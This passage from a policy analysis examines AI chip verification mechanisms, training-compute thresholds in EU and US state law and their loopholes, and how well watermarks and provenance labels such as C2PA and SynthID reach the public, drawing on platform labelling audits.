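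A purpose-built security processor should be much harder to defeat than that limit was. But its opponents might include governments that physically possess the chips, and no public test has shown that a mass-produced AI chip could hold out against them. Separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and inspectors inside data centres could do some of the same work. Combining several independent methods would be safer, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

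### How soon could these mechanisms be ready?

Location checks are by far the closest to practical use. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that they could be implemented in as little as six months. They also fit within the period of about a year that Avellar uses to define a near-term method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

| Mechanism | Current evidence | Likely lead time |
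|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Demonstration on H100s; related tool on over 100,000 Nvidia chips | Six months to a year |
| Hardware fingerprints | Small-scale tests | Uncertain |
| Expiring licences | Commercial versions for processor features | Two to three years if secure versions need new hardware |
| Compute metering | Ordinary performance monitoring, without protection against a dishonest owner | Two to three years if secure versions need new hardware |
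| Refusal of unapproved work | Designs, and a limit on cryptocurrency mining that users defeated | Probably more than three years |

The last three lead times are rough estimates based on the two to three years a major chip redesign usually takes, and they assume the research succeeds. Even then, new hardware would protect only chips sold after it arrived. Older chips would remain in use for years, and a mandate could make them more valuable on the black market.

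The timetable in the June 2026 text would allow time for some of this work. If that version of the Act became law this month, BIS would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. The Commerce Department would report on possible improvements by December 2028 and could then take up to two more years to require them. A stronger mechanism might not be required until the end of 2030, when the chips Congress is debating now would be several generations old.

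## Do training-compute thresholds catch the right models?

A training-compute threshold is based on the quantity that a meter inside a chip would record, but today developers count it themselves. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable and so potentially more dangerous.

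Lawmakers wanted a number that would be available before anyone could use the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains why training compute suits this purpose. Developers can estimate it while planning a training run, and a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. It also rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. Most importantly, it roughly tracks capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text. The link is much weaker for any single task, so compute is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

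### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model, C, with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to change the parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

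6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of a smaller Llama 3 model, the result is 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

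| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed the EU line if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

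A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. For example, 16,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed for 70 days would also do about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

### What happens above the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. When notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

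Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to the compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data). But only a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a safety framework, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the law defines this category by revenue. The developer and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two tests.

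An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used cost thresholds as well as compute thresholds. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, it would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

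Using both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold spares small companies, but it leaves gaps. A start-up with an enormous model and little revenue has lighter duties than a large firm, and a high-revenue company with a small but very capable model has none of these duties.

### How many models are above the lines?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

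Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, their range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, that developers would spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release, and that developers would keep dividing that share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

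Another forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), predicts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its less likely scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80 models. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so they are not independent.

The number of models regulators will have to deal with may differ from both forecasts. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, which would lower the total, but the EU might count heavily modified versions as new models, which would raise it. Even so, the EU threshold will probably soon cover far more models than Erben and colleagues think useful. They argue that a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close attention.

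The same dispute has arisen over a draft federal bill. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised the bill, which he said Anthropic had written. He objected that its training-compute threshold of 10^25 would eventually include much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

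### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. By Epoch's rough estimate, GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as V3. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models as methods improve, and it also catches more ordinary models as training budgets grow.

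Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that current laws count badly or not at all. They present them as gaps that lawmakers should close.

| Technique | What it involves | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training an existing model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Using an existing model to teach a new one | Up to 10 times less training compute |
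| Model expansion | Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20 to 76% less training compute |
| Extra inference | Letting a finished model work longer on each task | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference |

These figures are approximate, since most come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

The main form of model reuse is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student, although much of what the student learns comes from the compute used to train the teacher.

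Compute thresholds may underrate reasoning training even if the law counts it. This training teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, so a simple total was a fair summary. Epoch believes OpenAI later built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although part of that gain came from letting the model reason for longer. Using the same extra compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. An operation used for reasoning training can therefore add much more capability than one used for pretraining, but a threshold counts them equally.

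### Trading training for inference

Of the four techniques, extra inference is the hardest to fit into a training threshold, because it happens after training is over. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. If each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the model would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, which is well above the states' threshold.

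Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has a stake in whether thresholds work, because it has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In every period he studied, the gains from extra inference shrank and eventually levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given amount of inference. These results are good evidence against the extreme case, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27.

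His estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute is less reassuring. He concludes that training with one order of magnitude less compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which nearly matches Ord's estimate of 0.7 in the other direction. But in his main example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a 10^25 model that used 111,300, which is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. A smaller model also uses less compute per token, so the actual increase in inference compute may be smaller still. For an important task, it seems quite practical to use more inference to make up for one order of magnitude of training compute, which is the gap between the EU and state thresholds.

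Inference can also be part of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took roughly 500 times as much compute as learning from it. A regulator that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the moves were of little use for training any other model. But they would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data (training text written by another model), although the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things that count.

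### Gaming or ordinary progress?

No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a legal threshold on purpose. All of these techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Distilled models are cheaper and faster to run, and DeepSeek used less compute because it could not buy enough chips. Llama 3 70B falls just below the EU threshold, but Meta released it before the AI Act came into force, and its size suits customers with few machines.

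Anyone could see from the H20 chip's specifications that it fell just under an export limit. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP could exist without outsiders noticing. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that no developer deliberately stays under the threshold.

Developers do have an incentive to stay under a compute threshold, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned that a threshold encourages them to do so without making their models less dangerous. The incentive is probably strongest for a mid-sized company whose next model would fall close to the line. To get under the threshold, a leading developer would have to give up most of its training compute and much of its advantage over rivals. Erben and colleagues considered one way to evade the threshold, in which a developer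 combines several models and declares only the largest, and found no evidence that it would become common.

An undeclared model can cause the same harm whether its developer deliberately stayed below the threshold or simply trained more efficiently, but the two cases need different remedies. A clause that penalises deliberate avoidance would address the first, but only a change to the threshold or to the measure it uses would address the second.

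### The defence of a crude filter

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept these faults. They want officials to use compute to choose which models to examine, and then to examine those models using better evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot govern what happens after training. A crude filter can work well if a second stage corrects its mistakes. Airport metal detectors stop many people because of their belt buckles, which is tolerable because a guard can check each person in seconds.

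On paper, the AI Act has a second stage that can correct the threshold's errors. Developers can challenge the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, but the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that officials should consider. Compute thresholds will often miss specialised models like this, because a model can be excellent at biology without the broad, compute-intensive training that a chatbot needs.

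Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the second stage will have much effect. The AI Office has too few people to examine every general-purpose model, so he expects the presumption to act as a cutoff. This seems right for obscure models from small developers, but it is less convincing for famous ones, since officials would notice a new OpenAI release without a threshold. California's definition sets a stricter cutoff, because it excludes any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable.

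### Alternatives to a fixed number

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a compute estimate, only two would have remained above it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

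A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training run grew. It could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. When xAI's Grok-3 was the largest known model, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below it. A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a model does not become safer because a rival trains a bigger one. Developers would also find it hard to plan around a threshold that depends on other companies' undisclosed training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend in large training runs, which would depend less on any single company.

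Counting inference would close the largest gap in the current laws. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend it, but Ord points out that it would change what the law regulates. A model's training compute is fixed, but its inference compute depends on how people use it, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot know in advance how long others will run it on a hard problem. Total inference compute is not much help either, because a popular chatbot uses vast amounts answering millions of easy questions. As a compromise, Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Officials could apply this threshold before release, though they would have to judge what kind of training counts.

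Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they can't be run until a model exists, and good tests are expensive. The results also depend on which tools the model can use. Epoch notes that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same. Officials would still need a way to choose which models to test, so capability tests work better as a second stage than as a replacement for the first.

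The last option is to regulate developers instead of models. A company with large revenue or a large research budget would have duties covering everything it builds, including distilled models and systems it uses only internally. Officials could check its accounts more easily than its training runs. California and New York have adopted only part of this idea, because a company's revenue matters only if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If meeting either test were enough, the laws would cover more of the companies that a compute threshold misses, but also big firms that do nothing risky with AI. A new laboratory with plenty of investors and no revenue would escape a revenue test, so spending is probably the better measure.

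### How could a regulator check the number?

Regulators currently rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on these declarations in the regimes it examined, including the EU's. In this respect, they resemble the end-user forms used in the chip trade.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute estimated in two ways, from the model's size and training data and from the hardware used. Suppose a company declares a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but its records show 16,000 H100s in use for 70 days. The hardware estimate is six times the other. This may be innocent, because developers run many experiments that contribute nothing to the final model, and Erben and colleagues would leave those out of the count. But officials could use the mismatch to decide what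 to ask the company. A cloud company's records could provide a third estimate, though it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand them.

Officials could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch tested this on models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba that actually took 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have accused Alibaba of hiding a model that was legally below the threshold. The method might expose a developer that understated its compute tenfold, but it is too imprecise for close cases. Epoch did not apply it to reasoning models, because their extra inference distorts the comparison.

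Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder. Governments could register large computing clusters, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protect employees who report violations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for such employees, and that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

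## Do watermarks and provenance labels reach the public?

A mark in an AI-generated picture has to reach whoever sees the picture, whereas a compute threshold only has to work for developers and a few officials. Often the mark does not reach viewers. In early 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five social media platforms. The two best platforms labelled 67% of them, and Instagram labelled about one image in seven.

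Governments have mostly responded by requiring AI companies to attach signed metadata to files and hide watermarks in the content itself.

### Signed metadata

The C2PA standard takes its name from the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An AI image generator that follows the standard does three things, and a viewer's software does the fourth:

1. The generator writes a statement, called a manifest, saying for example that an AI model made the picture.
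2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to the company's name.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature and the certificate, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

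The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the statement since it was signed. The signer is usually the company that runs the tool, not the person who typed the prompt. For example, the credential Anthropic attaches to image files records Claude's involvement but does not identify the user.

A valid signature proves that the company made the statement, but the statement may still mislead. For example, a camera can attach a valid credential to a photograph of a staged scene.

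The bigger problem is that the manifest is stored alongside the picture, so software that copies only the picture leaves the manifest behind. The copy then looks the same as a file that never had a credential. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write that metadata is "often stripped accidentally". Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to remove the metadata.

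### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, is the most widely used. In the image version, a neural network called an encoder makes small changes, invisible to people, to a finished picture from any generator. A second network, the decoder, later checks for these changes without needing the original picture. It can also read a short hidden message that helps establish where the picture came from.

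The designers have to balance the watermark's durability, the quality of the picture and the length of the hidden message. A stronger pattern survives more compression and cropping but is more likely to spoil the picture. A longer message makes the watermark both less durable and more likely to spoil the picture. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive, which means raising c, the cost of defeating the mechanism in the earlier inequality.

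Watermark detectors also have to limit false alarms. In a comparison of SynthID with rival systems, each detector was set to flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. At that setting, a platform that received 100 million human-made photographs a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them. A stricter setting would reduce that number but miss more marked pictures that people had edited.

Audio watermarks hide a signal in the waveform, and Gowal and colleagues expect most of their lessons about deployment to apply to audio too. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026). By October the total was more than 180 billion items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). These totals count marked content, and many of the marks may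 never have led to a label that anyone saw.

### Watermarks in text

Plain text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark works through the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that adds a few steps each time a model picks a token:

1. The software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma).
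3. The software slightly raises the score of every green token, so the model chooses green more often when several words would do.

Anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can rebuild them later and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector therefore calculates how far the count is above chance:

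z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds its expected value. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) still calls z the standard score for green-list watermarks.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. The expected count by chance is 100, so the excess is 30. The formula's denominator is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, and dividing 30 by it gives a z of about 4.2. In theory, about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

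Length matters a great deal. In each row below, 65% of the tokens are green:

| Tokens in the passage | Green tokens | z | Unmarked passages that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The EU's code of practice requires watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which is about the length in the third row. Kalina Bontcheva, one of the code's lead drafters, said the threshold was set with text quality in mind, because watermarking harms only very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Detection also becomes dependable at about this threshold.

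Using a threshold of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. But they used a small model from 2022, and larger models tend to assign higher probability to a single next word, which makes their text harder to watermark. The false-alarm rates in the table are also too low. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. One cause is repetition. If a person repeats a phrase that happens to be green, each use adds to the count unless the detector counts the phrase only once.

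*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament instead of favouring one list of words. In a simple version, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities. A function based on a secret key and the preceding words gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. After three rounds, each with new scores, one token is left. Marked text therefore has a higher average score than unmarked text, which should average about 0.5.

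Google tested this watermarking method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. Anthropic has adopted a version for new Claude models and describes its limits in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The mark is sparse wherever only one word is right, as in a sum, most computer code or the title of a famous book. The detector works only for Claude, so a negative result can't show whether a person or another company's model wrote the text.

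### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets a technical mandate for providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and a conduct standard for deployers. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems produce. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

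These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Most of the evidence on labelling therefore comes from before the mandate fully applied.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out what providers who sign it will do:

- *Marking.* They will usually add both signed metadata and a watermark, because neither is good enough alone. Plain text needs only a watermark, since it cannot carry metadata.
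- *Detection.* They will offer a free detector. Small providers may charge heavy users, but not journalists, researchers or regulators. Providers may limit text detectors to verified experts, because the results are less reliable.
- *Interoperability.* By 2 February 2027 they will make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector.

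A company that does not sign must show national authorities that its own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section by 18 November. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not TikTok or the image generator Midjourney.

The mandate also affects people outside Europe. Anthropic is watermarking Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to one region.

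California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duties. It applies to AI providers with at least a million users and requires them to offer a public detector, as Indicator reported in August. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will also require large online platforms to check uploads for provenance data and show users what they find.

Since September 2025, China has required AI services to add both a visible label and metadata to their output, and platforms to check uploads for that metadata and label any content that carries it. If a platform finds no metadata but sees other signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated.

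| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers must mark content | Since August 2026, or December for older systems | Since August 2026 | Since September 2025 |
| Platforms must display marks | No general duty under the code | From January 2027 | Since September 2025 |

The EU's code only "encourages" signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online, it is unclear how the law would divide liability between the provider and the platform.

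### What the audits found

Indicator has tested twice whether platforms label AI-generated content. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. According to Indicator, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

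The second audit, in March 2026, used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. All five had promised to label AI content, but, as with the White House commitments, there was no penalty for breaking these promises.

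The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, attributed many of the failures to differences in metadata formats. Google and OpenAI used C2PA metadata, but Meta used an older format that the IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read only C2PA, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram, which Meta owns, read only the older format. Pinterest read both, but could not handle the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. Most of these files had a usable mark when Indicator uploaded them, but the platforms didn't look for it in the right place.

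The audits probably overstate the share of AI content that platforms label in ordinary use. Indicator chose well-known generators that add marks, whereas real users also post files from tools that add none and files that have already lost their metadata. Indicator also ran fairly few tests per platform, so differences of a few percentage points between platforms mean little, but the gap between LinkedIn and Instagram is much too large to be chance.

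### Three shares multiplied together

A label reaches a viewer only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives until upload, and the platform displays it. The share of AI content that people see with a label is therefore a product:

coverage = share marked × share surviving × share displayed

Suppose generators mark 80% of AI content, 60% of those marks survive, and platforms display half of the surviving marks. The public would then see labels on 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%, of AI content. These figures are invented, but they are useful for comparing remedies.

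| Change | Marked | Surviving | Displayed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Every generator adds marks | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Watermarks make marks last longer | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| Platforms display every mark they receive | 80% | 60% | 100% | 48% |
| Every generator adds marks, and they last longer | 100% | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The last row shows roughly what the EU could achieve through providers alone. Even if all AI content were marked and many more marks survived, more than half of it would still appear without a label. A rule requiring labels to be displayed would alone do slightly better in this example, because display is the weakest step.

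A watermark survives many edits that destroy metadata, but this helps only if platforms check for watermarks. The IPTC notes that software checking for them currently has to try each company's system in turn, which is a considerable burden for a platform that handles millions of uploads. The interoperability deadline in February is meant to fix this, so it may affect coverage more than the marking rules do.

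### Can people check for themselves?

A viewer who sees no label can upload the file to a detector. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 AI providers and ran 243 tests. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13. Among the other six, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's AI tool.

Indicator concluded that the seven seemed to be breaking the law. That is plausible under California's act, which already applied, although Indicator had to rely on web-traffic estimates to decide which companies had a million users. The case under EU law was weaker in August, because the providers' older systems had until December to comply and not all the companies had signed the code.

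Access has improved since then. On 7 October Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A positive result is close to proof that AI made or edited the file, but a negative result proves very little because the file may come from a company outside the scheme. Google also bars bulk queries, so a platform could not use the public site to screen its uploads (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

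Few people scrolling through a feed will upload a file to a separate website to check it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, uses the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for the result, where a provider fully meets its marking duty but a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing. Building the check into common software would help more. Google has begun adding SynthID checks to its search tools and Chrome, though users still have to ask for one.

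### What labels do to viewers

Viewers also have to notice and understand a label. The EU tested its new icons on people in several member states, and versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Fewer viewers would understand a small symbol alone.

Labels can change what people believe, though not always helpfully. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it arose largely because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

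An AI label therefore makes people somewhat more sceptical of both a fabricated photograph and an accurate chart that a charity made with AI. The EU's separate icons for fully generated and modified content could reduce scepticism of accurate content if people understand the difference.

Partial labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Those were fact-checkers' warnings about truth, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels. But if platforms label only a quarter of AI content, viewers could easily assume that a picture without a label is real. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by the IPTC, warned that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online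 trust".

Most of this research measures what people say about a post in a survey. It is weaker evidence of what they will believe a month later, after seeing thousands of posts with and without labels.

### Honest users

Watermarks and provenance labels work best for people who are not trying to hide their use of AI. Ordinary AI tools can add the marks automatically, so for this group an engineered constraint is better than relying on each user to remember to disclose.

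The main risk is that a mark exaggerates the AI's role. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own writing could find an AI signature on it. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable mark, but that translations carry the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

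The green-list formula partly supports Anthropic's position on proofreading. In a 4,000-token report where 65% of the AI's tokens and 50% of the author's are green, z is about 0.9 if the AI chose 5% of the tokens, which is not unusual. If the AI chose 25%, z is about 4.7, and a detector would flag the report even though the author wrote three-quarters of it. Claude's watermark uses a different method, but the same pattern should apply because longer texts provide more evidence.

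A teacher or employer would be wrong to treat such a result as proof that AI wrote the report. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Limiting text detectors to verified experts reduces the risk of this mistake, but it also prevents most readers from checking text.

### Careless platforms

The platforms' failures are the easiest to fix. Software that reads C2PA already exists, and Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". The platforms' breaches are also easy to detect. Indicator measured them by posting a few hundred files, and a regulator could repeat the test every month at little cost.

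Platforms have lacked an enforceable duty to show these labels. An ordinary rule would probably be enough. It would require platforms to display any standard mark that arrives with an upload, keep it in the file, and pay a penalty if audits show repeated failure. The regulator would not need to prescribe the software. California's platform duties will test this approach from January, and Europe could use the results to decide whether encouragement is enough.

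### Determined deceivers

People who set out to deceive can remove marks or use tools that never add them, especially open-weight models. According to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, detection "will never be complete". Marking will still catch some fraudsters who are lazy or don't know about it, and there may be many of them. But it offers little protection against a skilled group that wants to fake a politician's voice the night before an election. Marking more of the other AI content could even help such a group, if people come to trust whatever has no label.

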